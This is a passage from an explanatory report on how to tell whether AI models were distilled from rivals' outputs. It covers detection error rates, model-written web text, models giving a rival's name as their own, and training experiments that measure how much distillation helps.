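The probability that a positive result is right depends partly on how likely the explanation seemed beforehand, as it did with the traces in Olympic Destroyer. So a false positive rate of 2% doesn't make a positive result 98% certain to be right.

If half of 200 models are distilled, a test that detects every distilled model and has a 2% false positive rate will flag all 100 distilled models and 2 of the others. A positive result is then correct in 100 of 102 cases, or about 98%.

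Now suppose that many labs have trained on the teacher's text indirectly, through web pages or shared datasets, and that this makes 30% of undistilled models test positive. Then only 100 of 130 positive results, or about 77%, come from distilled models. If distillation had seemed only 10% likely before the test, a positive result would raise that to 27%.

The 30% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Chen and Du's 2% doesn't reflect this problem, because their independent models started from the same model as the suspects and then trained only on reference answers, so any of the teacher's text in the starting model affected both groups equally. A flagship model can absorb such text at any point in its training, and no public control group has gone through the same training without that text.

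Other evidence can raise the starting probability. If access records already made distillation 90% likely, a positive test would raise that to 97% even with a 30% false positive rate, but the test would add little to what the records showed.

A negative result does not rule out distillation. If a test caught 13 of 19 distilled models and had a 2% false positive rate, a negative result would lower the probability that a model was distilled from 50% only to about 24%.

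### Flagship models

Most of these experiments used one teacher, about a thousand examples and a student with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A lab like Moonshot trains far larger models, may use several teachers and follows imitation with a long period of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning seems to be the smallest of these problems. Jang and colleagues examined 12 public models that other groups had developed further from R1's students. SCOUT identified R1 as the source of all 12, including ten that had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new answers from R1. In 13 other series of models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the teacher's style remained detectable at every later stage. Chang and colleagues found that their watermark also survived reinforcement learning. But a frontier lab may do much more reinforcement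 learning than these groups did, and that could remove the traces.

Further training on a different teacher's answers damages the original teacher's trace much more. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them on 800 answers from another. After 120 of those answers (15%), SCOUT named the new teacher in 33 of 36 cases. In a second experiment, they trained students on 1,000 answers and then removed the new teacher from the list of candidates. SCOUT found the original teacher in 6 of 18 cases, no better than guessing. A lab could unintentionally hide its use of Claude by finishing training with examples from its own model.

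Mixing teachers needs to be considered separately from using them in sequence. Dream-7B's developers trained it on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues found that its style had moved towards both, but they knew which teachers to look for. Rawat and colleagues' method assumes at most one teacher, whereas the NSA, CISA and FBI list several teachers for some of the accused labs.

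Filtering probably matters less, because it removes whole answers and leaves the wording of the rest intact. R1's public students came from a pipeline whose filtering rules outsiders don't know, and both SCOUT and the earlier-version test identified their teacher.

Rewriting a teacher's words can make its traces harder to detect. Chen and Du trained suspect models on paraphrased reasoning and still detected all of them at the 0.05 level, but the suspects' scores fell towards those of the independent models, especially when a third model had done the paraphrasing. Unusual instructions to the teacher can also disguise it. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer in a special format, their success rate fell from 100% to 50%, and they had to show the candidate teachers examples of the student's answers to bring it back up to 75%. They don't know which model their test would pick out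 if one model wrote the training data and another rewrote it. This is a realistic problem, because Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Size may also matter, but there is little evidence either way. The largest model with a known teacher in any of these tests has 70 billion parameters, and flagships can have ten times as many. The proportion of training data that comes from the teacher probably matters more. In most of the experiments, the student's last round of training used only a teacher's answers, while in a flagship they could be a small part of a much larger mixture.

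### Why detection doesn't measure capability

A test's p-value measures how unlikely a trace at least this strong would be by chance, not how much training on the teacher's outputs helped the model.

Chen and Du trained their suspect models to perform about as well on separate questions as the model they had started from. The test still identified every distilled suspect, so distillation can leave detectable traces while hardly changing a model's performance.

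Rawat and colleagues' results also show that a detector can catch a student model that gained little and miss one that gained a lot. They gave their students two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. Their detector caught a Qwen student that had gained only 1 point on GSM8K and a Gemma student that had gained 15, but it missed six of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B. One of those seven had gained 12 points on GSM8K and another had gained 12 on MATH-500, so the detector missed at least one of these two. According to Rawat and colleagues, the strength of the signal depends far more on the teacher than on the student. A stronger trace of Claude in Qwen than in Kimi would therefore not show that Qwen had gained more.

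Similarly, the signal that appeared after 32 examples came from a single small update. The first 16 examples had left the model unchanged because of the way training began, so only the next 16 had any effect. That update was enough to reveal the teacher, but it is very unlikely to have made the student much better at mathematics.

A student can also lose the trace of a teacher but keep the benefit. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, students that switched to a stronger teacher typically gained 14 percentage points on both mathematics tests, and SCOUT soon stopped identifying the first teacher. Jang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the first round of training contributed to the final scores, because they had no matching students that had learned only from the second teacher.

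Rawat and colleagues' study has a similar limitation. It measures each student's gain against the same model before distillation, not against a copy trained on a thousand worked solutions from another source. Part of the Gemma student's 15-point gain may have come from training on mathematics, regardless of who wrote the examples.

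## Model-written web text and shared public data

Two models can resemble each other even if neither lab has queried the other's model. Both labs may have trained on the same human writing, or one may have trained on the other model's outputs from public sources.

### Four routes

Many labs begin with the same public code and crawls of the open web, often from a free archive called Common Crawl. Models that learn from the same pages pick up the same facts, stock phrases and errors. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Chinese company iFlytek gave this explanation when its Spark model appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to an OpenAI page for developers.

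Labs also buy data from contractors, who may sell similar material to several customers. Stanford CRFM reports that DeepSeek says it licenses proprietary datasets from third parties. Benchmarks are another shared source, because their questions and answers leak onto the web. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from its pretraining data because it was concerned about such leaks. It acknowledges that its method, which looked for matching runs of ten words, misses paraphrases.

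A third source is public datasets of conversations with AI models. WildChat, which researchers released in 2024, contains about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Other public datasets contain reasoning traces from open models such as R1. A lab that downloads WildChat and trains on it is knowingly using OpenAI's outputs, but OpenAI's records will contain no query from that lab.

The last route is the least deliberate. People use models to write product descriptions, blog posts and answers to homework questions, and crawlers collect these pages along with everything else.

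### How much of the web models have written

The best recent estimate of how many web pages contain model-written text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

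Detectors of AI-written text make many mistakes, so the researchers measured how often theirs were wrong rather than simply counting the pages they flagged. They ran their main detector on pages from before 2022, when almost all web text was human-written, and treated every flag as a false positive. They had set the detector to flag 1% of human text in English benchmarks, but it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 English pages and 28.5% of the pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language. On benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, it caught only about 72% of fully AI-written English texts and 36% of those in other languages.

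If a detector flags a share $f$ of pages, has a false positive rate $a$ and catches a share $s$ of AI-written pages, the true share is

$$\theta=\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

If the detector flags 27% of English pages, and $a=0.045$ and $s=0.725$, the true share is about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with a second detector for pages containing English and separate error rates for different types of page.

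Several narrower studies have also looked for AI-written text. One found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025. The Pew Research Center sampled English pages from Common Crawl, but reported the share that one detector flagged without correcting for the detector's errors. The marketing firm Graphite found that the AI-written share of new English articles levelled off from early 2025 to early 2026. The share in Common Crawl kept rising, which is consistent with Graphite's finding because the share among all pages can keep growing for years after the share among new pages stops growing.

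The 24% doesn't measure how much model-written text a lab trains on, because labs discard much of what they crawl. The share was lower on well-connected sites, which a quality filter might favour, at 12% on the most central sites and about 6% on American university and government domains. It was higher among pages only in English (33%) than among those with no English (17%). The study also counts a lightly edited page the same as one a model wrote from scratch, and its method can't identify which model was responsible.

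### DeepSeek's OpenAI-written pages

DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used to pretrain V3-Base, R1's base model, included answers generated by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the version of its paper with the full supplement, adds that the base model may have gained knowledge from other powerful models this way.

Outsiders can't count these pages because they don't have the data. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that models had written or edited roughly 9% of crawlable pages by July 2024, when V3-Base's data ended. The share in DeepSeek's data was probably lower, since labs filter their crawls and also use older ones. But V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 1% would be 148 billion tokens. That is close to the low end of Nathan Lambert's estimate of the total Moonshot and MiniMax took from Claude before February 2026. There can be a great deal of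 stray web text, but it probably teaches a model much less per token than answers a lab requests for a chosen skill.

The July 2024 cutoff is easier to check, since V3-Base's weights are public and anyone can test it on later events. If the cutoff is right, the web pages V3-Base was trained on can't have contained answers from OpenAI's o1, which came out that September. The o1-like text that Rawat and colleagues tentatively detected in R1 must then either have come from later training or just resemble the writing of older OpenAI models.

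Older models' answers could still have helped by making V3-Base better at guessing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, explains that reinforcement learning can move the correct answer to the top if it is already among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses. V3-Base already guessed well, and Science News notes that scraped model outputs may be part of the reason. DeepSeek says the worked mathematics and code in its pretraining data gave reinforcement learning plausible solutions to select from.

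DeepSeek tried to address this with a control experiment. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed, with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems didn't exist when Alibaba released the base model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

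So reinforcement learning can improve reasoning a great deal without any text from o1. But Qwen2-Math could still have learned from GPT-4's step-by-step solutions, and its 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek reports that an early 7-billion-parameter model, about the same size as Qwen2-Math, made no meaningful progress on the AIME under reinforcement learning. If the training methods were similar, what a base model has already learned makes a large difference, regardless of who wrote the text it learned from. To find out how much OpenAI's answers contributed, DeepSeek would have to pretrain a second base model without the pages that contain them.

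### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

Many models have given a rival's name as their own, which people often take as evidence of distillation. Li and colleagues found this in seven of 27 models in 2024. A later survey posted on the forum LessWrong, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, asked 102 models simple questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. At least 36 named another model at least once. The rate was 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 16% for DeepSeek V3.

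Models misstate their identity more often when the questions are trickier. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in puzzles and stories, and held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 directly stated a wrong identity in 82% of its conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B almost never did. Another model graded the answers, and no human annotators checked them systematically.

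The accused labs' models do badly on these tests, but so do some models that are unlikely to have copied the one they name. Google's Gemini-Pro has said in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself both ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Chinese. A simpler explanation than copying is that Chinese web pages mention those assistants more often. One commenter on the LessWrong survey pointed out that models trained on text from before 2022, and never taught a name, sometimes claim to be Siri or Alexa.

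A second LessWrong post, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, tests this with OLMo-3-32B, a base model whose training data is public. ChatGPT appears 62.8 million times in that data, and DeepSeek appears 65,831 times. The researchers trained copies of the model on 1,000 everyday questions, with answers from either people or another model, after removing any that mentioned AI models or labs. They then asked each copy who it was.

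| Further training | Calls itself GPT | Calls itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Human-written answers | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o's answers | 70.5% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answers | Not given | 52.8% |

OLMo called itself GPT nearly half the time after learning only from answers written by people. A model's claim to be ChatGPT is therefore very weak evidence that its developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. A claim to be Claude is more informative, at least in OLMo, which called itself Claude 2.8% of the time after learning from people's answers and 52.8% after learning from Claude's. The names had been removed from the answers, so the model must have connected Claude's way of writing with the name from its pretraining. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tested.

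This also means that a lab could accidentally train a model to call itself Claude by using any data in Claude's style, including data from a public dataset. A large Qwen model trained on Claude's answers called itself Claude 40% of the time but still kept its own positions on subjects such as Taiwan. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be noise.

A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on another model's answers. Training on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on what OLMo called itself. Developers can also train a model to stop giving the wrong name, which may be why the rate of wrong answers in Krishna and Jain's tests fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train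 both Qwen generations, so Qwen's drop probably doesn't mean that Alibaba stopped distilling.

Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names in their study were hallucinations, because the models' answers to other questions differed from those of the models they named. This is good evidence that none of the models was simply a rebranded ChatGPT. It doesn't rule out distillation, since a model trained on another model's outputs can still answer many questions differently.

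### The same mistakes and similar answers

Shared mistakes seem to be stronger evidence of distillation than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Yet models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

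Random guessing is too low a baseline for judging how often models share wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some answers marked wrong are actually right. Because of flaws in the test, all 37 models tested in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

More accurate models also make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the HELM results, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. A follower lab's model will therefore tend to make more of the same mistakes as a frontier model as it catches up, whatever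 method the lab uses, and 75% agreement with Claude on the questions both got wrong would be unremarkable.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as causes. But part of the correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two models that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

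Models also converge on questions with no agreed answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares over 200 models' estimates of that risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' ranged from 0% to 70%. Chinese models gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, equivalent to about 12% instead of 10%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Distillation could contribute to this convergence, but so could the same published estimates appearing in every lab's training data.

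The evidence is more contested for creative writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the models' metaphors about time fall into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the metaphors and found no such split. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. They still found some similarity with a stricter baseline, and they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

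### Second-hand distillation

A lab can also learn from a frontier model through an intermediary. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce, then released the models publicly. If R1's base model had learned from OpenAI models' answers on the web, the Qwen and Llama models may have acquired some of that knowledge. Thinking Machines' model, Inkling, may likewise have learned from Claude through Kimi K2.5.

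Whether this should count depends on what the estimate is for. The scores in this table are invented.

| Outputs removed from training | Score | Contribution | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | – | – |
| The lab's own queries to frontier models | 147 | 3 | The effect of blocking the lab's access |
| Also outputs of open models that distilled them, and public datasets of their answers | 145 | 5 | The benefit of all deliberate use of frontier models' outputs, direct or second-hand |
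| Also web pages that frontier models wrote | 142 | 8 | The total benefit of frontier models' text |

A government deciding whether to block access needs the direct contribution, 3 points. Including second-hand distillation would exaggerate the effect of blocking, because open models and downloaded datasets would remain available. An estimate of how much the leaders' outputs have helped their competitors should include it, because the text shrinks the lead just as much whether competitors got it directly or second-hand. Such estimates should give the two contributions separately.

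Some of what a second-hand student learns doesn't come from the original teacher, because the intermediary's developers add abilities of their own. R1's came largely from reinforcement learning. Removing model-written web pages also raises a question of fairness, because frontier labs crawl the same web. But a follower probably gains more from these pages, since much of the text comes from models stronger than its own, while a frontier lab mostly finds text from models weaker than the one it is training.

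### Ruling out shared data

A base model from before the teacher's release can help separate these explanations, because its pretraining data can't contain the teacher's text and any resemblance must come from something else. The LessWrong researchers tested nine base models and found that a teacher's style affected self-identification more in models with newer training data. Pythia, whose data predates ChatGPT, was the only one that didn't become significantly more likely to call itself GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers. But old base models are also less capable, so they can show that a method works without the teacher's text, as Qwen2-Math did, but not how a modern flagship would have performed without it.

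Another way to distinguish distillation from training on public text is to look for traits that public text lacks. Claude's usual tone is common on the web, but its full reasoning is mostly hidden. A close match with that reasoning would be better evidence of distillation than a match with Claude's final answers. It still wouldn't prove that the lab had queried Claude, since the reasoning could have come from a reseller or another lab. A provider could also give suspected accounts answers with a harmless quirk that no other customer sees. If the quirk then appeared in a released model, it probably didn't come from web pages.

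Researchers can also compare the accused labs' models with those of other labs. The models should be similar in accuracy, age and mix of training languages, since all of these affect resemblance. When the LessWrong researchers trained ten instruction-tuned models on other models' answers, only some Chinese models became much more likely to call themselves Claude or Gemini. The researchers don't know whether this is a sign of earlier distillation or whether other developers had trained their models more firmly to give their own names.

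Comparing an accused lab with unaccused ones will understate how much the accused lab borrowed if the others distilled too. Models with public training data, such as OLMo, make better comparisons because researchers can search the data for text written by a teacher model. However, few of these models are nearly as capable as the flagship models.

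## Training experiments that measure what distillation adds

Researchers can measure what distillation adds by training one copy of a model on a teacher's outputs and another without them, then comparing the scores. This shows how good the model would have been without the teacher, which we can't learn from finding a teacher's text in Kimi or Qwen. Nobody has published this comparison for a flagship model, but there are many for smaller models, and some of the most useful are in DeepSeek's R1 paper.

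### R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, V3-Base. R1 learned from worked examples at several stages, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem, and software gave each answer a reward $r_i$ for being correct and in the right format. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

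$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the correct answers have an advantage of 1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. If all 16 fail, no answer is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16, and a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance. Cold-start examples help a model get past the stage where all its answers fail.

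V3-Base could learn competition mathematics without example solutions because it already solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME. R1-Zero, trained from V3-Base by reinforcement learning, solved 77.9% after 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts. R1, which went through additional training stages, solved 79.8%.

DeepSeek therefore got almost all of R1's score on this test without showing the model any worked examples after pretraining. But V3-Base had already been trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero's score can't show how well DeepSeek would have done without any rival's text. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a critic of the version in Nature, points out that outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment because DeepSeek hasn't published the data.

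R1-Zero was also a poor product. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with R1's 83.3%, and 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a programming test, compared with R1's 53.3%. But it beat R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 75.8% to 71.5%.

DeepSeek says it made R1's cold-start data from R1-Zero's answers. It kept the correct and readable ones, then had V3 and human annotators make them easier to follow. V3-Base scored 59.0% on the AIME after training on thousands of these examples, before any reinforcement learning. That was a gain of 43 points, about 70% of what R1-Zero gained from its 5.3 million attempts.

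The examples were that good only because R1-Zero had already made those attempts. A rival's model could save a lab that work. If DeepSeek had bought equally good reasoning from OpenAI, it could have skipped R1-Zero and started reinforcement learning from about 59%. In the actual training, the later stages raised R1's score to 79.8%, only 1.9 points above R1-Zero's. On this test, the examples seem to have given R1 a head start without much changing its final score.

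### R1's students

DeepSeek next trained six Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1, using 804,745 examples. About 600,000 of them contained reasoning by an intermediate version of R1, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totalled 4.3 billion, a small fraction of the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Nathan Lambert estimated Moonshot and MiniMax had taken from Claude by February 2026. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the six models. The table gives their scores in per cent.

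| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Even the smallest student did better on the AIME than GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. But that student was 16 points behind GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge.

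The best public measurement of what a strong teacher adds to a 32-billion-parameter model comes from DeepSeek. To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek trained the Qwen base model of that size with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. The distilled version also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 7 points on GPQA Diamond.

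This result is weaker evidence about Moonshot or Alibaba, which aren't limited to small models. Reinforcement learning on the much larger V3-Base produced a higher AIME score (77.9%) than distillation into the 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve small models, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

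### Imitation before reasoning traces

Earlier experiments made distillation look much weaker. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. They collected most of the answers from conversations people posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

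But the workers had mostly noticed the style. On tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers asked one imitation model to compare two machine-learning algorithms, it wrote a neat list in ChatGPT's style, but the content was completely wrong.

Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in a factual test, the models came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Using a larger base model helped more than adding general conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones.

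R1's students did start from better base models. They also trained on nearly 30 times as much text as the largest set in the 2023 study, and they saw the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Because all three differed, comparing the two studies can't show which mattered most. Two experiments from 2026 tested the effect of the reasoning separately.

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning traces from small or mid-priced models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and another copy on the questions and answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the copy trained without traces scored 3.4% and the distilled copies scored 52% to 55%. On the harder MATH test, the scores were 11.3% without traces and only 12% to 16% with them.

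The GSM8K gain is probably inflated. The untrained model's score of 0.8% is so low that it may have been failing to give answers in the required form, in which case part of the gain came from learning how to finish an answer. The MATH result suggests that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn to write out reasoning and still be unable to solve difficult math problems.

*DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting a model's outputs, with one Qwen model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. Removing the reasoning cut distillation's effectiveness on MATH-500 to 46% of its normal level. Effectiveness stayed at 93% or higher on the two other tests and with the eight other defences. So hidden reasoning is especially valuable for teaching mathematics, which helps explain why the accused labs tried to make Claude write its reasoning out.

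A lab may not need much distillation data. *RLKD* (2025) describes a study in which 17,000 reasoning traces brought a 32-billion-parameter student model close to OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics and coding. Students could also learn to reach correct answers from traces in which many of the steps were wrong. This suggests that students partly learn a way of working, such as trying several approaches and checking the result, and apply it to knowledge they already have.

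### Stronger teachers, better teachers

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts*, the most thorough study of how to choose training examples. In most experiments, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and changed one thing at a time.

The weaker of two teacher models produced better students. DeepSeek-R1 beats Alibaba's QwQ-32B by 23 points on JEEBench, a test based on an Indian engineering entrance exam, and by 8 on GPQA Diamond. Yet students of QwQ-32B scored higher on average than students of R1, by 1.9 points when the training examples were about code and by 2.6 when they were about mathematics.

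The choice of questions mattered more. When R1 wrote all the answers, student models trained on the best source of programming questions scored 17 points higher on average than those trained on the worst. Two labs could therefore take the same number of answers from the same model and improve by very different amounts. Filtering out wrong answers, which many labs do routinely, made no clear difference.

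Other studies also found that the best teacher depends on the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models with 235 and 671 billion parameters were often less effective teachers than QwQ-32B. R1 was a poor match for a student with 3 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often produced worse results than teachers more closely related to the students. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) found that strong teachers generally helped capable students more, but that a student could learn less from a new teacher if it had already been distilled from another.

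*Klear-Reasoner* (2025), by contrast, compared QwQ-32B and two versions of R1 as teachers on the same questions, and found that the strongest, the later R1, produced the best student. So a stronger teacher can help, but a lab has to test this for its own model. The result is also hard to predict. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) found that how well a student predicts the opening of a teacher's ordinary reasoning doesn't show how much it will learn from that teacher. The paper's method therefore has every teacher begin by rephrasing the problem, and ranks the teachers by how well the student predicts the rephrasing. The paper also warns against choosing the reasoning that is easiest for a student to predict, since the unfamiliar steps may be the most valuable.

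In all these comparisons, a "worse" teacher is one that helped less than another. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the student got worse after training on answers from GPT-OSS-120B. Its score fell from 35.7% to 31.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 87.6% to 83.6% on MATH-500. The paper attributes the drop to narrow training, which can overwrite what a model already knows. The result gives some experimental support to Lambert's warning that a teacher's outputs can unexpectedly harm a student.

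More examples usually help if they are good. Guha and colleagues found steady gains as they increased the training set from 316 examples to 31,600. They then used QwQ-32B to build a set of 1.2 million examples, and a model trained on it averaged 55.3% across 12 tests. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 42.9%. Two other groups raised that model's average to 51.6% and 52.9% by adding reinforcement learning. Among these small models, better distillation slightly outperformed adding reinforcement learning to weaker distillation.

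### The argument from reinforcement learning

Some researchers expect the opposite for the largest models. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less useful because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in this training goes into generating attempts at tasks, and the model being trained has to generate them itself, so a lab can't use Claude's attempts instead. The lab needs its own chips, software and practice tasks, and Lambert considers the Chinese labs' systems for this excellent.

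A lab with no teacher can also make its own first examples by sampling many answers from its base model, keeping those that reach the correct result, training on them and repeating. This is slower than starting with Claude's reasoning and wastes computation on failed attempts, but researchers were doing it well before R1.

R1-Zero is the obvious evidence for this argument, and a more recent Microsoft model adds to it. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that Microsoft AI trained without distillation from other companies' models. Its developers left synthetic text out of pretraining, tried to remove AI-written pages, and started reinforcement learning without first showing the model any reasoning traces. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026, and solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Microsoft AI describes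 it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks.

This is strong evidence that a lab can build a very capable reasoning model without a rival's outputs. Some AI-written text probably got through the filters, but far less than in an ordinary web crawl. The result doesn't show how much longer the work took without a teacher model, because Microsoft didn't train a second version with one. Microsoft pretrained the base model on 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A lab with fewer chips might gain more from distillation, because each failed attempt would use a larger share of its computing power.

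*NaturalThoughts* (2025) replies to the argument by citing research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens kinds of reasoning the base model already has, whereas a teacher's traces can add new ones for reinforcement learning to explore. This fits what happened when DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on its early, small models. They failed to improve, and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The reply is weaker for a large base model trained on plenty of mathematics. Even if a model needs new kinds of reasoning, they can also come from people or from the lab's own earlier models.

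### Cold starts, grading and practice tasks

Although the student must make its own attempts, a lab can still use a rival's model to write the cold-start examples, grade the attempts and help build the practice tasks.

Cold starts seem to matter most when success is rare. An agent may need dozens of correct steps before it earns any reward. Even with a 90% chance of getting each of 30 steps right, it would complete the task only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30}$). In a comparison using WebSailor, an agent that searches the web, the version with a cold start ended up much better than the one without. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of research agents, reports that about half the papers it covers still skip the cold start for simplicity.

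*Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) gives figures for a small vision model that has to use tools and correct its own mistakes:

| Training | CountBench | CVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 71.98 | 75.34 |
| Cold-start examples only | 72.41 | 77.89 |
| Both | 74.92 | 83.83 |

On CVBench, leaving out the examples lowers the score by 8.5 points, and leaving out reinforcement learning lowers it by 5.9. The 8.5-point drop measures the value of having examples at all. Getting them from a rival would add less than that if the lab could write adequate ones itself.

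Training on too many of a teacher's examples may be counterproductive. *SPEAR* (2026) divided a fixed set of mathematics problems between imitating a teacher and reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did best when 30% of the problems were used for imitation, and its final score fell as that share rose further. This partly supports Microsoft AI's claim that imitation builds ability quickly but is a poor foundation for long reinforcement learning. But more imitation also left fewer problems for reinforcement learning, which could explain the decline. *SPEAR*'s reinforcement learning also used the teacher's reasoning, so even the version with no initial imitation had a teacher.

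Grading is useful for work that software can't easily check, such as creative writing. For *Writing-Zero* (2025), researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet critique pairs of texts, kept the critiques that agreed with known preferences, and used about 1,000 examples to prepare a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for training as a grader. Claude tended to favour whichever text came first, so the researchers also showed it each pair in reverse order and discarded inconsistent verdicts.

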